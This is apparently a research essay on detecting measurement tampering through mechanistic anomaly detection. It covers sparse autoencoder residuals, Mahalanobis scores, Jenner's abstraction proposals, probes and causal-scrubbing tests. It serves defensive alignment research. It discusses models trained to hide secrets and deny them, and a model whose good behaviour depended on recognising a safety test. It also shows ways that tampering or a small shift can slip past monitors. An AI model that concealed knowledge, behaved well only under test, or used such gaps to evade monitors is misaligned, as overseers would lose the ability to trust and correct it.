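The collapse is often incomplete. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested eight narrow image sets. In six of them, the features varied in roughly as many effective dimensions as there were classes, out of 2,048 available. Even so, in 38 of 40 training splits, novel inputs had more energy on average outside the main class directions than familiar ones did. In the experiments of *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), adding a loss that pulled each class into a tight cluster harmed detection.

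For an abstraction-based detector, the monitored network's activations correspond to the image, and the abstraction map corresponds to the network that extracts features. When a network completely collapses a difference between inputs, its later layers no longer contain that difference. An abstraction map doesn't change the monitored network, however, so the engineer can still examine the discarded directions in its activations.

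### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

The discarded part of a state is easiest to study in sparse autoencoders, because one can isolate it by subtracting the reconstruction from the original. Researchers call this residual "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, warns that they use the name for several quantities whose estimates are not interchangeable. Most often it means the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. The review lists autoencoders of three sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet, each of which explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

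An autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. In many language models, a few activations take enormous values, so a single direction holds most of the variance. If that direction holds a share w of the total and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan found that their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the share missed outside that direction ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

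Setting aside the dominant direction during training cut Qwen's error by about a third, which would still leave an error of about 22 per cent. The gap between the two measures was smaller in Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of sparse autoencoders, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported share.

A linear regression on the original activations can predict part of a sparse autoencoder's residual, so the residual is not just random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The regression explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the residual, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. They think this predictable part includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow.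 The part that the regression could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, even as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same words as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not be enough.

To see whether the residual affects outputs, Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the residual or the rest. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. What the autoencoder leaves out therefore matters for ordinary text, although this is no evidence that it contains anything harmful. (Inserting a reconstruction also creates an artificial state, and such interventions can activate directions that ordinary inputs leave dormant.)

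An average over all directions is weak evidence about whether one important direction survived. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, compares two sparse autoencoders trained with the same settings, one on general web text and the other on chat conversations. On chat data, the first explained 75.4 per cent of the variance and the second 81.2 per cent, which looks like a modest difference. The report also compares how well they reconstruct a "refusal direction", the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the chat one did.

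The report's explanation is that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for training to assign them one of about 32,000 latents. The experiment used only one autoencoder per data set, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a tampering detector's trusted inputs would be a more extreme case than web text, since they are supposed to contain no tampering.

### Watching all the activations

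If the discarded directions are still in the activations, the engineer could monitor the residual, or drop the abstraction and monitor everything. The standard score for this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Run PCA on the trusted activations, let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let yᵢ be how far a new input lies from the average along that component. The score is

D² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ

The score divides by λᵢ, so it rises more steeply along directions with little normal variance (*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, 2024). This seems ideal for detecting changes along a quiet direction. If v has a standard deviation of 0.01 on trusted inputs, a move of 0.5 is 50 standard deviations and adds 2,500 to the score.

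A less extreme shift along v can be hidden by ordinary variation in the other directions. If the activations are Gaussian and the engineer knows their true mean and covariance, each term in the sum is the square of a standard normal variable on trusted inputs, with mean 1 and variance 2. Over d dimensions, the score then has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is about 90.5 for 4,096 dimensions. A shift of 6 standard deviations along v adds 36 to the score on average, or 0.4 of the score's standard deviation. In a 64-dimensional abstraction, the score's standard deviation is about 11.3, so the same shift adds 3.2 standard deviations if the abstraction keeps v and nothing if it drops v.

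If the engineer sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of trusted inputs cause an alarm, the score over all 4,096 dimensions catches about 3 per cent of inputs with this shift, and the 64-dimensional score that includes v catches about 64 per cent. A detector that used only v would catch nearly all of them. Monitoring just the residual barely helps, because it still has 4,032 dimensions and the shift again raises the score by only 0.4 standard deviations. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) describes the same masking in simulations with 30 variables, where the anomalies lay along three directions but the Mahalanobis distance also included the irrelevant ones.

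By these numbers, the abstraction helps only if it keeps the right direction. A random set of 64 directions would capture, on average, one sixty-fourth of the squared shift. That would add about 0.56 to the score, or 0.05 standard deviations, which is worse than monitoring everything. The trusted inputs give no reason to keep v, so the engineer cannot count on doing much better than chance.

An anomaly can also be spread over many directions. Suppose the anomalous inputs vary 10 per cent more than trusted ones in every direction. Each term in the sum then averages 1.21 instead of 1, and the increases add up across directions. The table gives the average rise in the score, in units of its standard deviation on trusted inputs.

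| Change on anomalous inputs | All 4,096 directions | 64 directions, including v | 64 directions, without v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 6 standard deviations along v | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 10 per cent larger in every direction | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For the spread-out change, monitoring everything works far better than monitoring either abstraction. But an unfamiliar, harmless writing style might produce the same pattern, so a high score alone would not indicate tampering.

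The dilution comes from adding all the directions together. The engineer could instead check each of the 4,096 components separately and raise an alarm if any of them moves too far. A limit of about 4.7 standard deviations would keep the overall false alarm rate at 1 per cent, and a shift of 6 along one component would exceed it about 90 per cent of the time. But this works only if v is one of those components. If the shift is spread evenly over all of them, each moves by less than 0.1 standard deviations. For image classifiers, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) treats the main directions and the residual ones as two separate groups, though splitting off a few dozen directions leaves thousands in the residual.

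The Gaussian calculation also depends on a covariance that has to be estimated. With 4,096 dimensions and a limited number of trusted inputs, estimates of the smallest variances are unreliable, so engineers commonly add a constant to every variance. Yang and colleagues point out that this limits how much weight low-variance directions can receive. In the earlier example, v had a standard deviation of 0.01, and adding 0.01 to each variance would reduce the contribution of a 0.5 move from 2,500 to about 25. If most other directions vary much more than v, that contribution is again too small to notice.

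The anomaly is still detectable in principle, because the evidence is in the activations and an engineer who knew v would find it almost every time. But the engineer cannot identify v from the trusted inputs, and so needs another way to tell which directions matter. Jenner's proposal uses the network's output for this.

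## Why does an abstraction built to predict outputs drop what the model knows?

In the *Research agenda*, Jenner wants an abstraction to be as small as possible while still helping to predict chosen aspects of the output. A direction in activation space is therefore included if it affects those aspects. This criterion can exclude the directions that would reveal tampering, because successful tampering leaves the outcome looking right, and those directions may have no effect on the chosen aspects. With no limit on the abstraction map, Jenner's two requirements lead to an abstraction that contains only the predicted output.

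### The coarsest abstraction that keeps the output

Abstraction A is coarser than abstraction B if one can compute A's variables from B's. A coarser abstraction treats more internal states as the same. The argument below is a derivation from the definitions, though Jenner has also pointed out its central step.

Let g pick out the aspects of the output that matter, such as whether the predicted image shows a diamond. The earlier variable for "the value a will have later" generalises to any such g. From an internal state s, one runs the remaining layers and applies g to the result:

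A(s) = g(the output that s leads to)

A state s and the next state F(s) lead to the same output, so A(F(s)) = A(s). As before, the abstract step copies the value, so the consistency error is zero on every possible state.

No exact abstraction that predicts g is coarser than A. If B is any exact abstraction that predicts g, one can start from B(s), apply B's abstract steps up to the last layer, and read off g there. The result is A(s), so anyone who has B's variables can compute A's.

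This abstraction is useless for detecting mechanistic anomalies because, on a given input, its abstract states are a single value repeated at every layer. The consistency error is therefore always zero, and any score for unusual abstract states can depend only on the repeated value. The detector can flag only inputs that a filter on the chosen aspects of the output could also flag.

Making an abstraction perfectly consistent can stop it from flagging an input that a less consistent one flagged. In the three-number network, the abstraction that kept only the number a flagged the input a = 5, b = 3, c = 0 because it predicted a score of 5 instead of 7. The coarsest output-preserving abstraction computes 7 at the start and copies it, so there is no error to flag.

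The derivation assumes an unrestricted map. At the first layer, that map has to perform the network's entire computation, which a linear projection to 64 numbers normally cannot do. Jenner concluded that being minimal in this sense is not enough, because the abstraction finishes the whole computation inside the map and we learn nothing about the mechanism from it. He suggested that the map should be simple. Near the end of a network, however, little computation remains, and a fairly simple map may be able to finish it.

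It was not obvious that a single coarsest abstraction would always exist, since two abstractions can each keep something that the other drops. Jenner listed this as an open question in the *Research agenda* and later added that one does always exist, but he didn't think this was important progress. He had already doubted that this ordering would give the right definition of a good abstraction. The ordering puts infinite weight on exact consistency and on keeping the chosen information, which in practice might often leave the full computation as the only "abstraction".

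In the urn example from *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, if the chosen information is the product of the numbers of blue and red balls drawn so far, the abstraction must grow to include both counts so that it can keep the product up to date. In a network where thousands of activations interact, the same reasoning could require tracking nearly all of them. An engineer who insists on exact consistency may thus end up with only the output if the chosen information concerns the end of the computation, or with almost everything if it concerns intermediate states.

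### The vault with three states

The toy vault model first predicts whether the diamond is safe, gone behind a screen, or openly gone, and then computes the image. The table shows which of the five ways to group these states determine whether a diamond appears in the image, first on all inputs and then on trusted inputs, which include open thefts but no screens.

| Grouping of the three states | Predicts the image on all inputs | Predicts it on trusted inputs | Separates the screen from the safe diamond |
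|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | yes | yes | yes |
| Safe with screen; openly gone alone | yes | yes | no |
| Safe alone; screen with openly gone | no | yes | yes |
| Screen alone; safe with openly gone | no | no | yes |
| All three together | no | no | no |

Only the top two groupings predict the image on all inputs, and the coarser one merges the safe diamond with the screen. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90 per cent of the detector's inputs, gone with a screen hiding its absence in 2 per cent, and openly gone in 8 per cent. The abstract variable then has the value "diamond on camera" for 92 per cent of inputs, and about 2.2 per cent of those involve a screen. Because these inputs all share one value, the detector has to flag the whole 92 per cent or none of it, and flagging it all produces 45 false alarms for each screen caught.

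The owner wants the third grouping because its variable is "the diamond is in the vault". Across all inputs, this grouping doesn't reliably predict the image, because "gone" can lead to either image. On trusted inputs alone, it predicts the image perfectly and is just as coarse as "diamond on camera". The two variables take the same value on every trusted input, so Jenner's two requirements give no reason to prefer either.

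A detector built on the third grouping flags the screen only because its abstraction predicts the wrong image when the screen is present. If an engineer improved the abstraction until it predicted that image correctly too, while keeping it as small as possible, they would end up with the second grouping, and the detector would no longer flag the screen.

### What if the normal mechanism already predicts the camera?

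A reader raised a related objection with Jenner, that the network might never have learned to predict the image by way of the diamond because simulating the camera was easier. An automatic search for the mechanism behind normal outputs would then find the camera simulator. Tampered inputs would go through the same simulator, so the mechanism would not be new. Someone who could interpret the simulator might notice suspicious features in it, but part of the appeal of anomaly detection was that it would not require interpretation.

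Jenner gives the example of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, with a human auditor. The owner trains part of the network to predict the auditor's verdict and collects trusted cases in which close monitoring ruled out any attempt to deceive. If the company later forges documents and passes the audit, the hope is that the good verdict has a new explanation, which is that the auditor missed the forgery. But if the network always predicts the verdict by working out what the documents would lead the auditor to believe, it handles forged and honest documents in the same way.

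Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that he had glossed over it. He distinguished two settings for using a detector. In the first, humans can establish whether tampering took place if they spend enough effort. They might then build a trusted set broad enough that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable. This would still help against rare, high-stakes failures, including an AI system scheming against its operators. In the second, humans can check only the easy cases, and the detector has to generalise to harder ones. Jenner accepted that this requires something more, which could be interpretability or training methods that rely on assumptions about what networks tend to learn. He was far from confident in those training methods, but he also considered solving measurement tampering through interpretability speculative.

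The reply doesn't cover difficult cases that nobody can verify, because a broad trusted set doesn't help there. Those cases are much of the reason for wanting a detector.

How often the objection applies depends on what networks learn. ARC sees very little reason to expect that, in small artificial worlds, predicting what a human would conclude is easier to learn than reporting what is true. Larger systems may differ. Even a camera simulator probably has to represent the screen somewhere to get the details of the image right. So the network may contain information that the chosen outputs do not depend on, and researchers have measured such gaps in language models.

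### Knowledge that does not reach the output

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the knowledge that three language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) express with the knowledge in their internal states. They used about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer that is hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or who is married to whom. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

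Three of the methods used only the model's output probabilities. One used the probability of the answer, another adjusted that probability for the answer's length, and the third asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "True". The internal method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether an answer is correct.

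The probe ranked answers better than every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

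One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer.

An abstraction that kept only the probabilities of the answers would lose this ranking. The result doesn't show that a detector could recover it, however. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers, whereas a tampering detector has no labelled examples of tampering. They also tested only three output-based methods, and a better question might narrow the gap. And failing to recall who makes a bus is not deception. ("Quirky" language models, which researchers train to answer wrongly under a known condition, come closer to the detector's problem.)

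In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but when asked, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word, and a third followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret.

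On ordinary requests, the auditor guessed better in most settings when it also received words or descriptions read from the model's activations. Readings from the model before its secret training generally did not help. An abstraction that recorded only the denial would miss this information, because a model that did not know the user's gender would give the same answer.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, reading the model's internals helped less, and hardly any method worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations represent the secret on only a fraction of runs. Methods that worked only through the prompt did better, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time for two of the three types of secret.

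A fact that a model has learned may therefore be absent from its activations on a given input, in which case even a detector that monitors all the activations cannot find it. The results also depend on how the model was trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, narrow training data made the internal readings unrealistically effective for the model with the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data.

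### Information that can be decoded and information that the model uses

Finding a fact in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the fact affects the output. In the Volvo case, the probe could rank the answers correctly, but the information it used did not lead the model to produce "Volvo Buses". To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the output changes.

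*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a readout called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens defines a direction in activation space. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce the word now or later. Researchers can use the lens to read which words are strongly present in the activations, or to swap one word's direction for another's without changing the rest. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

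In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

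The coarsest output-preserving abstraction would keep the answer "8" and drop "spider", even though the network used "spider" to reach that answer. It drops information that doesn't affect the output, but it also drops information the network uses if different values of it lead to the same output. The second loss matters more for tampering. A network may need to represent the screen to predict the image, but the abstraction merges the screen with the diamond because both produce the same image.

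Other experiments used passages in a language that the text never names. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name an author, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. It must have used some information about the language to continue the passage, but apparently not the copy that the lens found.

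The lens missed information about line length that the model was using. When Sonnet continued a text, it broke lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

| Information and task | The lens shows it | Swapping it changes the output |
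|---|---|---|
| The spider, when counting its legs | yes | yes |
| The language, when naming it | yes | yes |
| The language, when continuing the passage | yes | no |
| The line length, when reporting it | yes | yes |
| The line length, when breaking a line | no | no |

An abstract variable built from a readout may track a copy of the information that the network doesn't use for the monitored task. The variable could then keep its usual value while the computation that performs the task changes.

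The part of a representation that the model uses for a task may also be small. In tests where the model named something it was thinking of, the component that the lens could read held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept's representation. Swapping that component brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. Training a map to reconstruct the activations puts little weight on such a small component.

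The paper also reports signs that a model recognised a safety test without saying so. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during these evaluations. When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had not shown before, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. An abstraction that only had to predict whether the model behaved well could leave out this recognition. The lens is approximate, and in its basic form it only covers concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so the absence of such words from the readout would not rule out that the model had recognised the test.

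### Predicting more than the final output

If an abstraction keeps only what it has to predict, an engineer can make it keep more by adding prediction targets. With several targets g₁, g₂, …, the coarsest exact abstraction keeps the full list of their values. It merges two internal states only if every target has the same value for both, so adding a target can separate states but never merge them. The abstract step still only copies the list, and the consistency error is always zero. Detection therefore depends on whether tampering produces a combination of values that is unusual on trusted inputs.

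Extra sensors are the simplest additional targets. ARC describes a small grid world in which a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. The cameras report colours and the plate reports weight. A robot can push the diamond and some rocks around the grid before a robber arrives. If the robot put a diamond-coloured rock in front of only one camera, the other camera and the plate would still reveal the theft. But the robot could put diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and push something of the right weight onto the plate. If the sensors report at every moment, they might still briefly detect the exchange, unless it happens between two readings. And if the owner selects plans by whether all three sensors look good, adding a sensor also adds a requirement that a tampering plan can be selected to meet.

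Another of ARC's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, passes one sensor and reaches a second one 200 steps later. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. A third sensor halfway between the two would usually distinguish these cases, because a single glider has to pass it after 100 steps. But a third glider could pass the middle sensor at that same step, and then all three readings would match those of a single glider.

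Hypothetical questions are harder to prepare for because nobody has to install a sensor for each one. Suppose the model can predict the view from any of 20 positions in the vault, and a screen gives a convincing view from 12 of them. A question about a random position has a 40 per cent chance of exposing the screen, and three independent questions have about a 78 per cent chance. A good fake diamond looks right from all 20 positions, so these questions would never expose it.

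We can also ask the network about the diamond itself. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than the other output-based methods in every setting, and this was the main reason Llama's gap was small. But for the Volvo B58, Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" a 98 per cent chance of being correct. The models that concealed secrets had learned to deny them when asked. A question about the diamond adds one more output, which the network could produce by simulating what a person would believe. On trusted inputs, the diamond is there whenever a careful observer would believe it is, so training on those inputs does not favour an honest answer over a simulated one.

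Later consequences can distinguish states that look the same now. A fake diamond and a real one produce the same picture tonight, but a jeweller may tell them apart next month. To use that appraisal, the engineer needs a model that predicts that far ahead, because a network that only computes the next hour of video has no internal state for it. The tamperer must also be unable to control the appraisal. If the harm is irreversible, a target that supervisors can check only afterwards comes too late to protect this diamond, though it may provide training data for the next vault.

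The engineer could also use targets that no human understands. ARC expects that models in its toy worlds may need to predict additional data, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how the world works. It imagines that humans cannot read this data, so nobody could use it directly to state what they want. An abstraction that has to predict the data would still keep the difference between a diamond and a painted rock, but it would also keep the position of every harmless rock. The more it keeps, the closer it comes to monitoring the full state, where harmless variation can hide a small shift. The engineer then has to decide how much detail to keep, which the outputs alone do not determine.

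ARC's atom-for-atom replica of the diamond is the extreme case. No later appraisal or view from a new position would distinguish it from the original, because the two differ only in their history. A target about the past, such as "this is the object that was here yesterday", would distinguish them if the model computes it. But on trusted inputs, an object that looks like yesterday's diamond always is yesterday's diamond, so a model trained on those inputs could learn to check only the appearance.

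## Do intervention tests reveal what the abstract states conceal?

Changing a network's internal state can expose an anomaly that observing the network misses. In the three-number network, resetting b while leaving c alone exposes a cancellation that raises no alarm, but only if the engineer makes the change while running the anomalous input.

Researchers designed the standard intervention tests to check whether an abstract model describes a network correctly over a whole set of inputs, not to detect anomalies. Someone building a detector would run them on trusted inputs. Their usefulness for detection therefore depends on which wrong models they reject on those inputs, and on whether passing them provides any evidence about an anomalous input.

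### Three tests of an abstract model

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compare three tests in a common setting. They treat the network as a graph in which each node computes its value from the nodes that feed into it. The abstract model is a smaller graph whose nodes each correspond to one node of the network.

An interchange intervention can replace several nodes at once. The network runs on a base input, while each chosen node takes the value it would have on its own source input. The abstract model gets the same replacements, and the test compares the two outputs. The test doesn't require translating activations into abstract values, because the source inputs supply the values on both sides. But since it compares only outputs, even perfect accuracy does not show that the variables in between match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points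 out that the theory also doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, changes only the network, replacing node values in ways that should not matter if the abstract model is right. Suppose that, according to the abstract model, a node records only whether the input number is greater than 3. On an input of 5, the test may compute that node from 8 instead. Nodes that the abstract model leaves out get their values from randomly chosen inputs. The test then checks whether the network's average loss, its measure of error, has changed.

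Causal scrubbing also copies nodes so that different routes through the network can carry different inputs. If A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and B and C both feed D, there are three routes from A to D. Two of them pass through B, so the test makes two copies of B and can mix three inputs in one run. Replacing nodes in the original graph can mix only two. The extra mixing makes the test stricter, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the abstract model.

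The third test, locally consistent abstraction, is Jenner's consistency condition applied at every node. It needs an explicit abstraction map, which an engineer can learn, and it accepts the abstract model if any map makes the two routes around the square agree. (The map has to leave the output as it is, or it could send every output to the same value.)

| Test | What it replaces | What it compares |
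|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Chosen nodes, in both the network and the abstract model | The two outputs |
| Causal scrubbing | Whatever the abstract model says is replaceable | The network's average loss before and after |
| Locally consistent abstraction | Nothing, or the values that feed one node | That node's abstract value and its predicted value |

The local test is an intervention only when the values that feed a node come from different inputs; if they all come from a single input, it is only an observation of the network.

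### Where the tests disagree

One network in the comparison does the same calculation twice and averages the results. Both copies, p and q, equal the input x, so the output is (p + q)/2 = x. The abstract model includes only p and sets the output equal to it.

On any single input, p and q are equal and the output equals p, so the local test finds no error and accepts the abstract model. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both reject it. An interchange intervention with a base input of 2 and a source input of 10 sets p to 10 but leaves q at 2, so the network outputs 6 where the abstract model predicts 10. Causal scrubbing would replace q, which the abstract model treats as irrelevant, and could change the output from 2 to 6.

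For anomaly detection, however, the rejected model may be more useful. Suppose that p is 10 and q is 2 on an anomalous input. The model with one copy predicts 10, but the network outputs 6, so the consistency error is 4. A model with both copies would predict 6 and produce no error, although a detector that scored p and q jointly would still detect that they differ. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev warn that too strict a test could force the abstract model to include the mechanism that the detector should flag.

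The local test is stricter in other cases. If a network's output never changes, an abstract model can contain any invented calculation before the output and still pass a test that compares only outputs. The local test rejects such a model because it checks the intermediate steps. Causal scrubbing even accepts a model in which every node stores everything it receives. In such a model, all the information matters, so no replacements are allowed and the model cannot fail the test.

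The effect of small errors also depends on whether a test compares single steps or outputs. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and the abstract model does the same with 32-bit numbers. The error at each step is small, but after enough steps the two simulations diverge completely, and the abstract model fails tests that compare outputs.

Whether a test exposes a wrong abstract model also depends on how many nodes it replaces at once. For example, suppose a network has five components that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the majority decides the output. In a wrong abstract model of this network, two components check for "at least 5", two for "at most 10" and one for both, and the output is "yes" if at least four are positive. Replacing any one component never makes the network and the model give different outputs. But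 if the base input is 1 and both "at least 5" components take their values from a run on 18, the abstract model counts four positives and outputs "yes", while all five components in the network are negative and it outputs "no". Early interchange tests changed only one node at a time, so this model would have passed them.

### Wrong models that pass causal scrubbing

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues ran causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The method mostly worked on this graph. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, shuffled labels gave an error of 68.2, and the error rose as the hypothesized order got further from the true one.

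Other wrong hypotheses passed the test. If a single abstract node stands for "sorts the list", the test cannot distinguish quicksort from mergesort, because both give the same result. A hypothesis that split the algorithm into steps would be easier to refute. This matters for safety because two procedures that agree on every tested input can behave very differently on others. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should reassure us only as much as we would be reassured by the most malicious implementation that fits it.

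Hypotheses can also pass because errors on different inputs cancel in the average, whereas in the three-number network two influences cancel within one run. In one example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last element is either +1 or −1, and the network always outputs the sum plus 2. The hypothesis wrongly claims that the last element is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces +1 and the error drops from 2 to 0. In another quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. Otherwise it stays at 2, so the average is still 2 and the hypothesis passes.

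In an even simpler case, a network returns the first of two bits when its task is to say whether they differ. The test accepts the claim that it returns the second bit, because returning either bit gives the wrong answer half the time.

Looking at the error on each input would expose both mistakes. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested judging a hypothesis by the worst set of replacements it allows instead of the average. Commenters disagreed about how strict to be. One argued that a network contains random interference, which an explanation of its average performance shouldn't have to reproduce. Another replied that a mechanism whose effects average out on one set of inputs may be decisive on another. The reply seems more important for anomaly detection, because the anomalous inputs are that other set.

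### The interpretability illusion

Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so newer tests replace the state along a direction in activation space instead of replacing a whole node. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until replacing the state along it changes the output as the abstract model predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test without carrying the variable in normal runs.

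Their smallest example takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The output does not depend on the first value, and the second is zero on every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a test replaces the base state's component along the direction that weights the first two values equally, using the component from the source state. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the network ignores, and used it to activate the second, which is normally zero. Because the new output equals the source input, the direction appears to store x.

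Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to find this answer. They trained one direction for this order in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that, by their analysis, has no effect on the output.

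| Location | What the swap replaces | Average fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward layer | Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward layer | Whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
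| Residual stream | Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the feed-forward layer carried the order of the names, replacing the whole layer should have worked at least roughly as well as replacing one direction. Instead, replacing the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. The researchers even found an effective direction in that layer after randomizing its weights.

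In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They also object to the check that removes the disconnected part. In the small network, the third value carries x, but its direction has a disconnected part, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that removing that part makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the third value.

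The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the check ranks the two in the wrong order. Rescaling each shortened direction to unit length makes both swaps give 5, and the check then cannot separate them. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it eliminates the loss. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this small network artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates exchanges the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different parts of the model.

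The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues treat 4.2 per cent accuracy as a failure to find anything, since their own work routinely reaches much higher accuracies, such as about 85 per cent for a larger model. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall in preference of about 50 per cent, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that three components, each shifting the preference by half, would together flip the answer. The groups largely agree about the layer itself, because Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names.

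In the three-number network, b is also dormant on trusted inputs, but anomalous inputs activate it. A dormant pathway is therefore a distraction for someone studying normal behaviour, but it could be what a detector is meant to find. A successful swap shows that the pathway can change the output, but not that any input activates it.

### States that a network never reaches by itself

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce states that no input would. This happens partly because interventions can combine coordinates from different states. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, taking one coordinate from one point on its edge and the other coordinate from another can give a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In language models, three common intervention methods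 all produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate hidden pathways. In one worked example, the researchers add the average difference between two classes, A and B, to a state from class B. The network then classifies the state as A, as intended, but only because of a unit that is inactive on every natural state of both classes.

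An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. In an extended version of the example, the network normally switches to a third answer when a context value exceeds 1, but after the intervention it switches at 0.75. A test that used only context values below 0.75 would miss the change, and Grant and colleagues say trying every possible context is infeasible.

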